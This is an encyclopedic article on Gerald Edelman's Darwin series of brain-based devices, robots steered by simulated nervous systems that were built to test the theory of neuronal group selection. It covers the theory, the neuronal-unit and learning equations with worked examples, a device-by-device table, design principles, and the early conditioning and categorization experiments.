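# The Darwin brain-based devices: robots with simulated reentrant nervous systems and the question of machine consciousness

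## What the Darwin devices were and what theory they tested

The Darwin devices were a series of automata that the biologist Gerald Edelman and his colleagues built at the Neurosciences Institute, a small private research centre in the United States, from the early 1980s to the 2010s. The first three existed only as computer simulations. Most of the later ones were physical machines with cameras and motors, steered by a simulated nervous system. Darwin VII roamed an enclosure containing metal blocks, gripped them and "tasted" them by measuring how well they conducted electricity. Striped blocks conducted well and blobbed ones poorly. After about ten encounters, as Edelman reported in *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (2007), the machine usually gripped the striped blocks and backed away from the blobbed ones on sight, although nobody had programmed it with a rule about either pattern.

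Edelman wanted to know whether a simulated nervous system based on his theory of the brain, first published in 1978, would produce animal-like behaviour when it controlled a body. He later based a theory of consciousness on the same ideas and named a conscious artifact, a built object with experiences of its own, as a distant goal of the work.

Edelman came to the brain from immunology. In 1972 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for research on how antibodies recognise an almost unlimited range of invaders. The body carries a great variety of antibodies and multiplies those that happen to fit a germ, rather than designing one for each. In the obituary *Darwin's neuroscientist*, Seth (2014), a former colleague, saw this principle of variation and selection throughout Edelman's career. Edelman founded the institute in 1981 on the campus of the Rockefeller University in New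 York. George Reeke worked with him on the automata of the 1980s, and Olaf Sporns joined them later in the decade. Jeffrey Krichmar recalls in *Neurorobotics* (2018) that he came for an interview in late 1998, when Darwin V already existed, and went on to build several of the later machines with the engineer Jim Snook and others.

Edelman chose the name Darwin because the simulated brains learned by selection from a repertoire of many different circuits. This selection took place inside a single simulated brain while the device was operating. Despite the name, the devices did not evolve over generations, as robot controllers do in evolutionary robotics, a separate field that developed in the same years. Researchers in that field score a population of controllers, keep the best and mutate them to make the next generation.

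### Why Edelman did not call them robots

In *Brain based device*, part of an interview filmed in July 2005, Edelman granted that the machines looked more or less like robots but insisted that they were something else. He said that engineers in artificial intelligence controlled a robot with logical programs and feedback circuits, while his group simulated a brain and let it control the machine. A brain-based device is thus a physical machine with sensors and motors, in which a simulated nervous system modelled on vertebrate anatomy guides behaviour. The nervous system is made up of neuronal units. In most of the Darwin devices, each unit represents the average activity of a group of neurons, and in the last ones, a single neuron that fires spikes. Darwin VII had about 20,000 units and 450,000 connections. Edelman conceded that no computer of the time could come near the billions of connections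 in a real brain, and that the machine's body was nothing like a human one.

He also said of his group that "we never cheat", meaning that they wrote no algorithm to control behaviour. But the simulated nervous system was itself a computer program, and the builders decided its anatomy, its reflexes and which events would count as good or bad. They did not, however, give it any instruction linking a particular sight to a particular act. In 2005 they also built a soccer-playing machine on a Segway scooter, outside the numbered series, that combined a simulated brain with conventional programs for some of its reflexes. Edelman called such designs hybrids. Krichmar calls the brain-based devices robots, but the difference that mattered to Edelman was in the controller rather than the body.

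The Neurosciences Institute used an approach it called synthetic neural modeling, which meant simulating a nervous system in anatomical detail, putting it in a device, and giving the device a task in a real environment. The institute reasoned that a nervous system works only by interacting with a body and its surroundings. A simulated environment would contain only what the programmer had thought to include.

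### An unlabelled world

The devices tested the theory of neuronal group selection, also called neural Darwinism. Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, started from two observations that he thought did not fit the comparison of brains with computers. First, even within a species, nervous systems differ between individuals by far more than an engineer could tolerate in a machine that had to work reliably, yet the animals behave adaptively. Second, a newborn animal receives light, sound and pressure, whereas a computer receives data in a format that somebody has already fixed. The physical world obeys laws, but those laws do not divide it in one unique way into objects and events.

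An adult sees a cup, a table and a shadow, but nothing in the light that reaches an infant's eye marks where the cup stops and the shadow begins, or shows that the cup is the thing worth reaching for. Darwin VII was in the same position, since its camera delivered patterns of brightness without labels such as "stripes". Edelman called the world an unlabelled place in this sense, and an animal must either inherit the criteria for dividing it up or make them itself.

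Edelman used the term "perceptual categorization" for sorting sensory signals into groups that matter for behaviour, without being told what the groups are. A toddler who has met three dogs does this when reaching out to a fourth of a different size and colour. It does not require language. Edelman pointed to experiments in which pigeons saw a few photographs of, say, fish and then responded correctly to many new fish pictures.

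### Selection in three steps

Edelman's theory of how a brain could form categories that nobody gives it has three parts. All three concern neuronal groups, which are sets of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons.

Development supplies the variety, because genes do not specify the wiring of a vertebrate brain point by point. Cells divide, migrate, stick to one another, send out branches and die, and each of these processes depends partly on what neighbouring cells are doing and partly on chance. The overall plan of a brain region is much the same in every member of a species, but the fine branching varies between individuals and from place to place within the region. Each region therefore has a large stock of slightly different local circuits, which Edelman called the primary repertoire.

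Experience then strengthens some populations of synapses (the connections between neurons) and weakens others as the animal behaves, without greatly changing the anatomy. Circuits whose responses helped the animal become more likely to respond to similar signals, and they form a secondary repertoire. Edelman qualified the analogy with evolution because successful circuits are amplified in place, rather than leaving more offspring as successful variants do in natural selection.

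The third part is reentry, the ongoing exchange of signals between separate neural areas along many parallel, reciprocal connections. Edelman needed it because the brain has no master area that combines the responses of all the others. When a red ball rolls across the floor, different parts of the visual cortex respond to its colour, shape and movement, yet a person sees one ball. Neuroscientists call the question of how this happens the binding problem. In a simple case with two areas, one responds to shape and the other to movement. The ball activates some neuronal groups in each area at the same time, and the connections between these active groups tend to strengthen. The next time the ball rolls by, activity in either area helps to trigger the matching activity in the other, and signals again pass back and forth. After many encounters, the two sets of responses become linked without a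 third area comparing them.

Edelman sharply distinguished reentry from feedback. A thermostat uses feedback. It receives a temperature reading through one channel, compares it with a set temperature, and corrects any difference. Reentry runs along many channels at once, has no fixed input or output, and doesn't correct towards a preset value. In his account, reentry between two brain areas can also settle conflicts between them and produce responses that neither would have given alone.

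Edelman wrote that the theory should be discarded if neuronal groups did not exist as units of selection. As evidence for these groups, he cited recordings from the visual cortex of cats. While a moving bar was in view, neighbouring neurons fired together in a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second, and distant areas synchronised, even in opposite halves of the brain. When experimenters cut the fibres that join the two halves, the coordination between them disappeared. These findings are good evidence that neurons act together and that long-range connections coordinate them, but weaker evidence for selection, since a group could fire in unison however it had formed. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was unpersuaded and in 1989 mocked the theory as "neural Edelmanism". Seth thinks the jibe has lost some of its force now that neuroscientists pay more attention to the behaviour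 of neuronal populations.

If a device whose simulated nervous system has varied circuits, changeable connections and reentry learns to categorise objects, those mechanisms are sufficient for the task. Only experiments on animals can show whether animals do it the same way.

### Value

Selection needs a criterion, so Edelman gave his devices a value system, a set of simulated neurons that respond to innately important events and adjust how strongly connections change elsewhere. Sweetness is such an event for a baby. The baby does not have to learn that sugar is pleasant, and because the taste matters, it remembers the look of the spoon that came just before. In Darwin VII, high conductance served as the pleasant taste. The choice was arbitrary, and Edelman remarked that it could equally have been reversed.

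The builders influenced the devices most directly through the value system, which marks a taste as good. Edelman compared value with what animals inherit from evolution, and the comparison is fair up to a point, because animals also start with preferences. The value system does not specify categories, so the device has to learn that stripes go with the good taste. Edelman's claim that his devices learned without instruction therefore applies to the categories but not to the preferences.

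### From categories to consciousness

Edelman set out a full theory of consciousness in his 1989 book *The Remembered Present*. He combined the parts already described with the anatomy of the thalamocortical system, which consists of the cerebral cortex, the thalamus, and the two-way connections within and between them. The thalamus relays signals from every sense but smell to the cortex. Its relay stations for sight, hearing and touch exchange signals with the cortex but not with each other. A surrounding layer of cells inhibits these stations and so can favour some over others.

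In *A theory of consciousness*, from the same 2005 interview, Edelman proposed that these circuits expanded greatly in the age of the reptiles from which birds and mammals descend. He put this at perhaps 250 million years ago but admitted that he could not be exact about the date. The expansion allowed a new reentrant link, through which areas towards the back of the brain that handle perceptual categorization could exchange signals with areas further forward that hold memories shaped by value. An animal with this link can make an enormous number of discriminations that an animal without it cannot.

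On this theory, the link produces primary consciousness, the experience of a unified present scene without language or a narrated self. A dog that sees its bowl and hears a tin opening would experience one scene, shaped by its memory of earlier meals, without needing to think of itself as the one experiencing it. Higher-order consciousness is being conscious of being conscious, with a past and a future that one can narrate, and its full form depends on language. Edelman and Giulio Tononi, a colleague at the institute, later used the term "dynamic core" for the activity they believed underlies consciousness, a shifting, strongly interconnected pattern in the thalamocortical system. The neurons that belong to the core change from moment to moment, so it is not a place in the brain.

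### The series, device by device

Popular accounts often confuse the devices' numbers, and the builders sometimes did too. In the 2005 interview, Edelman credited Darwin IV with learning to avoid blocks marked with blobs, a task he attributed to Darwin VII in his 2007 paper. Krichmar once writes "Darwin X and IX" in a passage about Darwin X and XI. Bioprocess Online (2000), a trade news site, called a block-tasting machine NOMAD, a name the institute had already used for a mobile device in 1994.

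The titles in the Neurosciences Institute's list of its scientific papers from 1982 to 2017 don't include device numbers. Krichmar's history gives the numbers for Darwin IV, V, VII, X and XI, and McKinstry, Fleischer and colleagues (2016) call their humanoid machine Darwin XIII in *Imagery May Arise from Associations Formed through Sensory Experience*. In the table, an asterisk marks a paper matched to a device by subject and date. Years are those of the main paper, and titles are shortened.

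| Device | Year | Body | Task | Main paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, II, III | by 1990 | Simulated | Recognising patterns | Reeke, Sporns and Edelman, *Synthetic neural modeling: The "Darwin" series*\* |
| IV | 1992 | Physical | Conditioning | Edelman and others, *Synthetic neural modeling applied to a real-world artifact* |
| V | 1998 | Physical | Learning preferences, predicting the value of objects | Almássy, Edelman and Sporns, *Behavioral constraints in the development of neuronal properties* |
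| VI | uncertain | Physical | Uncertain | None firmly matched |
| VII | 2002 | Physical | Telling good from bad blocks by sight and sound | Krichmar and Edelman, *Machine psychology* |
| VIII | 2004 | Physical | Binding the visual features of objects | Seth and others, *Visual binding through reentrant connectivity*\* |
| IX | 2004 | Physical | Telling textures apart with whiskers | Seth and others, *Texture discrimination*\* |
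| X | 2005 | Physical | Finding a hidden platform | Krichmar and others, *Characterizing functional hippocampal pathways* |
| XI | 2007 | Physical | Navigating a plus-shaped maze | Fleischer and others, *Retrospective and prospective responses* |
| XII | uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | None firmly matched |
| XIII | 2016 | Physical, humanoid | Mental rotation of objects | McKinstry and colleagues |

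Darwin VI very probably had a body, because Fox (2005), in *The robot that thinks like you*, a magazine report from the laboratory, counted Darwin VII as the fourth robot after three versions without bodies. Darwin XII is harder to identify. One candidate is the humanoid that McKinstry and Edelman (2013), in *Temporal sequence learning in winner-take-all networks of spiking neurons*, trained to repeat a sequence of arm postures. It was about as tall as Darwin XIII and used motors from the same maker, but these similarities are not enough to establish that it was Darwin XII.

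### The institute after New York

By the early 1990s the institute had outgrown its arrangement with Rockefeller. It could no longer raise money without competing with its host, Edelman explained in *The importance of the Neurosciences Institute*, and it had a chance of funding for its own buildings. It also lacked laboratories. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported a plan for a new building on the Scripps campus in California, with half the space for laboratories and half for offices, computers and a library. The Neurosciences Institute dates its move to La Jolla, a district of San Diego, to 1993, while Seth puts it in 1992. From 1995 it occupied a three-building complex with a concert-grade auditorium, and its staff grew to about 45. Seth remembered a "monastery of science" where the whole scientific staff ate lunch together, at tables just large enough that neuroscience was the only topic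 they could all share.

Edelman struggled for years to shield his researchers from continuing money worries. In 2012 the Neurosciences Institute gave up its experimental laboratories and moved to smaller quarters in the village of La Jolla. According to the institute, its theoretical work now concentrated on how consciousness arises from nervous system activity. Edelman worked there until a week before his death in 2014, at the age of 84. The institute then began to close down its research, and finished doing so in 2018. The paper on Darwin XIII, which listed Edelman as an author, came out two years after his death. The parent foundation survived and turned its support to a new Center for Advanced Neural Systems under Andrew Schwartz, a neurobiologist at the University of Pittsburgh who had once worked at the institute.

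## How the simulated nervous systems were built and run

Synthetic neural modelling grew out of a limit on what experimenters could record. According to Krichmar and Edelman (2005), in *Brain-Based Devices for the Study of Nervous Systems*, electrodes could then record at most hundreds of neurons while an animal performed a task. *Machine Psychology* (Krichmar, 2002) pointed out that no one could follow a living animal's behaviour through every level at once, from molecular events to movement. In a simulated brain, the builders could save the activity of every unit to disk in every cycle and later look up what any unit had been doing when, for example, the machine turned left.

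A project usually started with a task that biologists already gave to animals. The builders simulated the brain regions that biologists had linked to it, took the pattern of connections from published anatomy, and used the simulation to control a robot body. They then compared the machine's behaviour and recorded activity with animal data. According to Krichmar and Edelman (2008), in *Design Principles and Constraints Underlying the Construction of Brain-Based Devices*, construction also forced the builders to settle details that a verbal theory can leave open. They had to decide how many units an area had, where each connection went and how fast it could change.

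### One cycle of Darwin VII

Each simulation cycle updated the whole nervous system once. For Darwin VII, a cycle took about 200 milliseconds. Its simulated nervous system ran on a separate cluster of up to 12 Pentium IV computers, and a radio link carried sensor readings from the robot to the cluster and motor commands back.

Suppose Darwin VII is facing a striped block. The computer cluster receives the camera image, crops it to the central square, reduces it to 64 by 64 pixels by averaging, and scales each pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white). These 4,096 numbers become the activities of the 4,096 units in an area that represents the retina's output. Three more areas of the same size model early visual cortex. One responds to short horizontal lines, one to short vertical lines and one to blobs, because the designers gave each a fixed template to compare with every part of the image. The stripes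 strongly excite one of the line areas.

All three connect to a grid of 28 by 28 units modelled on the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region where neurons respond differently to different kinds of object. These connections can change, and they are not arranged by position, so a unit in the grid may receive signals from anywhere in the image. Active spots in the grid suppress activity around them, and activity settles into a few separate patches. Stripes and blobs produce different patches. The pattern of activity across the grid is the closest thing Darwin VII has to a perceptual category.

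The grid connects to two motor areas of 18 units each, one for approaching and gripping, the other for backing away. If one area's activity exceeds the other's by more than 0.3, the machine performs the corresponding act. Before training, only the taste sensors can excite the motor areas strongly enough to produce that difference. Meanwhile, an area modelled on the colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps animals turn towards things, uses a wider view from the same camera to steer the wheels towards anything that stands out in brightness. The commands go out by radio and the machine rolls forward. The block now looks larger and has shifted in the camera's view, and the next cycle begins with that image.

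Later machines ran the same loop at other speeds. Darwin VIII took about 100 milliseconds a cycle. The patent on it, *Mobile Brain-Based Device for Use in a Real World Environment* (Seth, McKinstry and colleagues, 2009), describes a master program that sent the image and sensor data to every computer in the cluster. Each computer updated its share of the units, and all of them exchanged results before the next cycle. A Segway-based machine that learned to steer between traffic cones took about 40 milliseconds a cycle, using six compact computers that it carried.

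### The arithmetic of a neuronal unit

In Darwin VII and Darwin X, a neuronal unit stood for the average activity of roughly 100 neurons over about 200 milliseconds. Its activity s is a number between 0 (silent) and 1 (firing as fast as possible). Edelman printed the equations in the supplement to his 2007 article. For ordinary connections they come down to two steps, here with P in place of his longer symbol POST:

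Pᵢ(t) = φ Pᵢ(t−1) + (1 − φ) Σⱼ cᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)

sᵢ(t+1) = tanh( gᵢ Pᵢ(t) + ω sᵢ(t) ), or 0 if the result is below σᵢ

The letter i marks the receiving unit, j a sending unit and t the cycle. The strength of the connection from j to i is cᵢⱼ, which is negative if the connection inhibits. The sum runs over all the units that send signals to i. Pᵢ is the total input to the unit, and φ sets how much of the previous cycle's input persists. The scaling factor gᵢ sets how strongly the unit responds to input, ω sets how much of its own activity carries over, and σᵢ is its firing threshold. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and compresses large ones so that activity cannot exceed 1.

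The patent on Darwin X, *Mobile brain-based device having a simulated nervous system based on the hippocampus* (Edelman, Krichmar and Nitz, 2008), gives settings for every area, and this example uses some of them. In CA1, a part of the hippocampus, g is 0.75, ω is 0.5 and σ is 0.05. For connections to CA1 from CA3, a neighbouring part, φ is 0.75 and the starting strengths lie between 0.45 and 0.60. The activities in the example are invented. A CA1 unit has an activity of 0.40 and a lingering input of 0.40. Two CA3 units with activities of 0.8 and 0.6 connect to it, each with a strength of 0.5.

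The new signals add up to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. The total input is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.475. The unit's next activity is tanh(0.75 × 0.475 + 0.5 × 0.40) = tanh(0.556), or about 0.51. That is well above the threshold, so the activity rises from 0.40 to 0.51. The cluster repeated this calculation for tens of thousands of units in every cycle.

Treating 100 neurons as one unit saves a great deal of computing, but it assumes that neurons act in groups, which is a claim of the theory of neuronal group selection. The results from these devices therefore cannot be evidence that such groups exist in animals.

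### How connections change

Plastic connections are those whose strength can change. The basic rule is a modified form of one that Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed in 1982, known by their initials as the BCM rule:

Δcᵢⱼ = η sᵢ sⱼ B(sᵢ)

Here Δcᵢⱼ is the change in strength and η is a fixed learning rate. Since the activities of both units multiply the change, nothing happens when either is silent. The function B decides between strengthening and weakening by comparing the receiving unit's activity s with a threshold θ:

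- B(s) = −k₁ s, when s is at most θ/2
- B(s) = k₁ (s − θ), when s is between θ/2 and θ
- B(s) = (k₂/ρ) tanh(ρ(s − θ)), when s is above θ

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how steeply connections weaken and strengthen, and ρ, which is always 6, makes strengthening level off. The threshold changes by 0.25(s² − θ) each cycle. When a unit stays very active, its threshold rises, which makes its inputs harder to strengthen further.

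For the connections from CA3 to CA1 in Darwin X, η is 0.05, k₁ is 0.90 and k₂ is 0.45. If the CA1 unit is at its new activity of 0.51, the more active CA3 unit is at 0.8 and the threshold is 0.20, then B is 0.075 × tanh(1.86), or about 0.071. The connection strengthens by 0.05 × 0.51 × 0.8 × 0.071, or about 0.0015, from 0.5000 to 0.5015, and the threshold rises to 0.215. If the CA1 unit's activity had been only 0.15, the connection would have weakened by about 0.0003. A final step, left out here, rescales the strengths so that they cannot grow without limit, so strengthening one connection weakens others.

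Some pathways change under the influence of the value system. For Darwin VII, Edelman gives this rule:

Δcᵢⱼ = V [ η sᵢ B(sᵢ) − ε (cᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ(0)) ]

The connection starts with strength cᵢⱼ(0), and the constant ε pulls it back towards that value, which is a simple kind of forgetting. According to the accompanying text, the change also depends on the sending unit's activity sⱼ, but sⱼ does not appear in the printed formula, which is probably missing a factor.

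V is the value signal. It depends on S, the average activity of the value system, and on d, the number of cycles since that system became active, which runs from 1 to 9:

V(d) = 1 + f(d) [S + (d − 1) V(d − 1)] / d

The weight f(d) is 0.1 in the first two cycles, rises through 0.3 and 0.7 to 1.0 in the fifth and sixth, and falls by the same steps to 0.1 in the ninth. If S stayed at 0.5 throughout, V would start at 1.05, peak at about 3.2 in the sixth cycle, and fall to about 1.2 by the ninth. The peak would come a little over a second after the taste, and connections would then change about three times as fast as with V at 1.

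In this formula V is always positive, and both good and bad tastes excite the value system, so both speed up learning. They differ in their fixed connections from the taste sensors to the two motor areas. When Darwin VII tastes a striped block, the taste excites the units for approach while the stripes excite their patches in the inferotemporal grid. The connections between those patches and the approach units can then strengthen until the sight of stripes alone triggers approach.

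Darwin X had a value signal, called TD, that could be positive or negative. Its builders took the signal from temporal difference learning, a reinforcement learning method in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions of reward. TD compared the value system's current activity with its activity 13 cycles earlier, and was positive if activity had risen. When the robot reached the hidden platform, a fixed reward of 1 replaced the current activity in this comparison. When it came too close to a wall, TD was the earlier activity minus 1, which was zero or negative.

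If value activity is 0.2 shortly before the robot reaches the platform by chance early in training, TD on arrival is 0.8, and connections change a great deal. After training, the places along the way excite the value system by themselves. If its activity has already reached 0.9 on the approach, TD on arrival is only 0.1, and connections change little.

The two published versions of the rule that uses TD differ. Edelman and colleagues multiply η, both units' activities and TD, so TD alone determines whether a connection grows stronger or weaker. In the 2007 supplement, Edelman replaces the sending unit's activity with B(sᵢ) and adds the forgetting term. There, a negative TD combined with a negative B would strengthen a connection. Anyone rebuilding Darwin X would have to find out which version the builders ran.

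### The phase variable in Darwin VIII

Activity levels alone do not show which features belong to the same object, which is known as the binding problem. If a red diamond and a green square are both in view, units for red, green, diagonal lines and horizontal lines are all active, but their activity levels do not link red with the diamond. Each unit in Darwin VIII therefore also has a phase, a second number that represents when its group of neurons fires relative to other groups. Two units can be equally active but have different phases. Units with similar phases represent groups that fire in synchrony.

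A unit's phase takes one of 32 values spaced evenly around a circle. Each input adds to the receiving unit's total at the sender's phase and, by a smaller amount, at neighbouring phases. The simulation subtracts a threshold from each total, then draws the unit's new phase at random, with probability proportional to what remains. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and the inputs add up to 0.9 at phase 8 and 0.5 at phase 24, the remainders are 0.6 and 0.2. Ignoring the spread to neighbours, the unit then has a three in four chance of taking phase 8. Its new activity depends on the input at its new phase. If no input exceeds the threshold, the new phase is simply random.

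Learning also depends on phase. Connections between active units tend to strengthen when the units' phases are close and weaken when they are far apart. In pathways that the value system influences, the change also depends on how the receiving unit's phase compares with the value system's.

Seth and colleagues chose this method because it represents timing with less computation than simulating single spikes, as the institute's later models did. The method limits what can be concluded from synchrony in Darwin VIII. A unit tends to adopt the phase of its strongest inputs, so the model's rule guarantees some agreement in phase between strongly connected units, but not that the units for red will agree with those for the diamond rather than those for the square.

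### How the builders wired reentry

Darwin VIII's visual system has four stages, V1, V2, V4 and IT (inferotemporal cortex), named after areas of the primate brain. V1, V2 and V4 each have six subregions, two for colours (red and green) and four for lines at different angles. Signals travel forward from each subregion to its counterpart in the next stage, and then from V4 to IT. Each IT unit receives input from three V4 units, which the program picks at random from three different subregions.

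Reentrant connections run back from IT to V4, from V4 to V2, and from the area that steers the machine to V4. Others run sideways between subregions within V2 and within V4. Subregions for colour and subregions for line angle excite each other, while the red and green subregions inhibit each other, as do subregions for different line angles. When the red diamond comes into view, units for red and units for diagonal lines therefore reinforce each other and can settle on a common phase.

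Within the visual areas and on the return routes between areas, the excitatory connections are voltage-dependent. The builders modelled them on NMDA receptors, molecules at real synapses that respond fully only when the receiving neuron is already active. The equations multiply the signal by the receiving unit's ordinary input, P, if P is above a threshold. Otherwise the signal has no effect. With settings from Darwin X, an ordinary connection with a strength of 0.40 from a unit with an activity of 0.5 would carry a signal of 0.20. A voltage-dependent return connection with the same values carries 0.475 × 0.20, or about 0.095, when the receiving unit's ordinary input is 0.475, and nothing when that input is 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.10. Signals on the return routes can therefore boost activity that the camera image has already caused, but cannot start it.

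Seth and colleagues demonstrated the principle in a network of three units. Two received steady input that carried no timing information and excited the third, and return connections linked all three. Within ten cycles, all three were in phase. In the full device, cutting many of the reentrant connections between areas made it worse at picking out its target.

Darwin VII had no reentrant connections, and the Darwin VIII patent lists this among the earlier machine's limitations. Edelman's own diagram of Darwin VII supports the patent on this point, which matters because inventors have a motive to stress the faults of earlier machines. In the diagram, the sensory areas connect forward to the motor and value areas, and the only broad route back is the value signal, which changes how fast connections learn. The machine also had no voltage-dependent connections. Its success with the striped blocks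 is therefore evidence about selection and value, but not about reentry, the part of the theory that Edelman's account of consciousness most depends on.

In Darwin X, signals from the visual and heading areas entered the hippocampal region through the entorhinal cortex, the strip of cortex next to the hippocampus. They circulated there, then returned to the visual and heading areas through voltage-dependent connections.

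### What the simulated brains contained

The thalamus is central to Edelman's theory of consciousness, but *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*, a short paper on Darwin VIII by Seth, McKinstry and colleagues, lists cortical, tracking, auditory and value areas and no thalamus. The table's figures for Darwin X come from its patent, and those for Darwin XI come from Krichmar and Edelman.

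| Device | Areas | Neuronal units | Connections | Main parts | Thalamic nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VII | 18 | 19,556 | About 450,000 | Visual, auditory and motor cortex, colliculus, taste, value | None |
| VIII | 28 | 53,450 | About 1.7 million | Visual cortex, colliculus, auditory areas, value | None |
| X | 50 | 90,000 | About 1.4 million | Visual and parietal cortex, hippocampal region, basal forebrain, motor area, value | Anterior thalamic nucleus, which supplied the machine's heading |
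| XI | 50 | 90,000 | About 1.4 million | As Darwin X, with whiskers and a laser range finder | None named, though it had a head direction system |

The 2007 supplement rounds Darwin X up to 100,000 units and 1.5 million connections. The totals for Darwin XI are probably approximate too, since Krichmar and Edelman give one set of figures for both machines, although they count 576 units in Darwin XI's CA1 and the patent lists 400 (a 20 by 20 grid) for Darwin X. The totals also overstate how elaborate the devices were. In Darwin VIII, for example, 28,800 of the units were in V1, and the filtered camera image set their activity directly.

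The thalamic nucleus in Darwin X handled only the machine's heading. A set of 360 units, one for each degree of the compass, estimated the heading from the turning of the wheels. They passed it to the simulated anterior thalamic nucleus, a grid of 900 units with another 900 inhibitory units, which sent it on to the entorhinal cortex and received signals back. Since the entorhinal cortex is part of the cerebral cortex, Darwin X had one two-way link between thalamus and cortex. It had no thalamic relay for sight, because the camera image went straight to the simulated visual cortex, and it lacked the inhibitory layer that surrounds the relay stations in a real thalamus. Darwin XI had an internal compass for its heading. It may have kept the same nucleus, since its builders started from Darwin X's platform.

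Darwin VIII modelled part of the visual cortex, and Darwin X modelled mainly the hippocampus and the areas around it. None of these four devices modelled the whole thalamocortical system.

### What the designers fixed and what experience changed

The designers chose the areas, which of them connected, and, within a range, how dense and strong the connections were at the start. They also chose the visual filters, the learning rates and the events that excited the value system. Darwin VII was built to drive forward by default, back away from walls and close its gripper on anything that entered it. It tracked bright objects using fixed connection strengths that the builders had taken from learning experiments in an earlier study.

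Darwin X had more hand-designed parts. A simulated basal forebrain damped the hippocampal region in a rhythm that the designers wrote out as a list of 13 numbers, and it adjusted the damping to keep a set share of units active, such as 5 per cent in CA3. After every 39 cycles of driving, Darwin X stopped and faced three directions in turn, and the program measured activity in the motor area for each. The program then used the standard softmax formula to choose the new heading at random, with each heading's probability proportional to exp(40M), where M is the measured activity. A heading with an activity of 0.50 was about seven times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.45. This step is hard to reconcile with Edelman's claim that his group wrote no algorithm to control behaviour. The machine still had to learn the location of the platform, which the formula did not contain.

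The program chose the individual connections and their starting strengths at random within the limits of the plan, so each new simulation differed in its detailed wiring. This random variation corresponds to Edelman's primary repertoire. The builders called each simulation a subject, and they trained seven subjects in Darwin VII's body and nine in Darwin X's.

Experience changed only the strengths of the plastic connections and the thresholds that governed their learning. No device in the table grew new units or connections. In Darwin VIII, only the connections within IT, from IT to the value system, and from IT to the tracking area were plastic. In Darwin X, connections within the hippocampal region and from CA1 to the value and motor areas were plastic, but the visual pathways were fixed.

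### The builders' design principles

In the Darwin X patent, Edelman and colleagues list four principles. The machine should perform a task, be controlled by a simulated nervous system that reflects the brain's structure and dynamics, operate in the real world, and have behaviour and neural activity that can be compared with data from animals. Krichmar and Edelman expanded the list to six by adding perceptual categorization and a value system.

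The designers gave the most weight to anatomy, which they thought other modellers had often ignored. They believed that brain function depends on how regions interact, and that a model with realistic neurons but arbitrary connections would not capture it. Darwin VII follows this principle loosely, and Darwin X follows it most closely, because its designers took the relative sizes and connections of its hippocampal areas from measurements in rodents.

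The builders argued for a real environment partly on practical grounds, because a room supplies noise, changing views and several kinds of signal without extra programming. They also argued that a modeller who draws an object on a computer has already decided where it ends and the background begins, whereas a robot looking at a shape on a wall has to find that boundary itself. But the builders designed their rooms as well. Darwin VII worked among black walls on a black floor, and the only patterns it could see were the white ones on top of the blocks, so the builders had already done much of the work of separating objects from their background.

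The task gave the researchers a score, and biologists could interpret the score if the task was modelled on an established animal experiment. The machine also needed a few reflexes so that it could begin to explore, as a newborn animal does. Krichmar and Edelman contrasted this approach with conventional robotics, in which an engineer must specify the rules or the error signals in advance. The contrast is weaker for their traffic-cone machine, which learned to anticipate collisions from an error signal that its designers had specified, namely the readings of infrared sensors that detected nearby cones.

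The devices were meant to be compared with animals at the levels of behaviour, whole brain systems and single units. Krichmar and Edelman expected these comparisons to test theories of the brain and to help designers see where the next simulation should be closer to the animal.

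## Experiments on conditioning and perceptual categorization

Edelman held that perception depends on action. Movement changes what the senses receive, so he expected categories to form in loops of sensory and motor areas, which he called global mappings. In his 1993 review, he rejected the idea that a sensory area first categorises an object and then runs a program to move the body. The earliest automata could not test Edelman's view because they had nothing to move. *Synthetic neural modeling* (Reeke, Sporns and Edelman, 1990) presented Darwin I as a study of pattern recognition in selective systems, and Darwin II as a step towards more neuron-like recognition units.

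### Darwin III: an eye and an arm in a simulated world

Darwin III was simulated entirely on a supercomputer. It stayed in one spot and had a movable eye and a four-jointed arm, with a sense of touch in the last joint. Objects of different shapes drifted across its field of view. One random number generator chose and moved the objects, and another started the activity in the simulated nervous system. This made it harder for the programmers to accidentally fit the brain to its world.

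Darwin III's eye learned to follow objects using a simple value, which Edelman put as "seeing is better than not seeing". At first, when an object appeared at the edge of its view, the eye jumped in no particular direction. When a jump happened to bring the object to the centre of the retina, the strong stimulation there excited the value system, which strengthened the connections that had just been active. This made a similar jump more likely the next time an object appeared in the same place. The value system responded to success but did not indicate which way to look, unlike the trackers engineers normally build, which measure how far an object is from the centre and correct the difference.

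Controlling the arm was a harder problem, known as Bernstein's problem after the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein. A four-jointed arm can reach the same point in many ways, so the position of a target does not determine how far each joint should bend. Edelman again proposed selection, this time from a varied repertoire of movements. In every recorded movement, the tip of the arm started from the same position. It set off in many directions before training and headed for the target afterward.

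In the categorization test, Edelman's group presented 55 objects in eight trials each and counted a flailing movement of the arm as the response. The responses separated objects that were both striped and bumpy from those that were smooth or had no stripes. The eye could detect stripes, and bumps presumably registered through touch, so the sorting combined two senses. Although no program contained the rule "striped and bumpy", the builders had put both features into the simulated world and equipped the machine to detect them.

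When the group removed the value networks, behaviour no longer converged. Edelman expected this, and the design made it almost inevitable, because the value networks determined which connections grew stronger. The result therefore shows little more than that the simulation worked as intended.

Edelman acknowledged two other limits. The random numbers could not rule out a hidden bias, since the same people had designed the networks and the objects. Darwin III's behaviour was also hard to compare with an animal's because its world was so simple and specialised.

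### Darwin IV: sorting blocks in a real room

To get around these limits, the group gave the next simulated nervous system, Darwin IV, a physical body. This was NOMAD, a wheeled machine about a metre high with a camera and a snout connected to an electromagnet. The nervous system ran on a supercomputer and controlled NOMAD by radio.

Darwin IV learned to track a light moving along a random path, and to approach coloured blocks and carry them to a home position. In the sorting task, its electrically conductive snout produced a value signal when it touched a block. After a series of these contacts, the machine could sort the blocks by how much light they reflected, wherever they lay. To do so, it had to combine built-in reflexes with learned behaviour in the right sequence. It failed when the group cut or interfered with the value circuits, as one would expect after Darwin III. Edelman's review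 gives no success rates.

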